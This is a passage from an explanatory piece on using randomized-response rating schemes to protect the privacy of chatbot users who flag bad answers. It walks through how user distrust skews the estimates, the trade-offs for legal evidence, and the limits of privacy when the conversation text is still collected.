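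The method fails if users don't trust it, and distrust can distort its results more than those of a direct survey. Suppose a fifth of the people who should respond "yes" under the coin-flip rules say "no" instead, because they don't want a complaint on record. The company then gets 28% "yes" responses and calculates that only 6% of answers were bad. If it had asked users directly and a fifth of those with bad answers had lied, its estimate would have been 16%.

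The app could randomly reverse a quarter of the responses itself before sending them. If a fifth of users with bad answers still lied, the estimate would again be 16%, because the app would reverse their false responses at the same rate as any others. But users would have to trust software they can't see, whereas the two-coin method is easy to understand.

Randomization would also weaken some evidence. A user who sued over dangerous advice couldn't use the stored rating to prove that they had complained. The totals could still show that the company knew a certain kind of answer often failed.

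Most importantly, randomized response protects the rating but not the conversation's text, which OpenAI can currently train on once a user rates an answer. To give the father much protection, the company would have to collect the randomized rating without the chat, perhaps with only a broad topic such as "family law". It could then learn which topics get the most bad answers, but it couldn't train a reward model on the exchange that went wrong.
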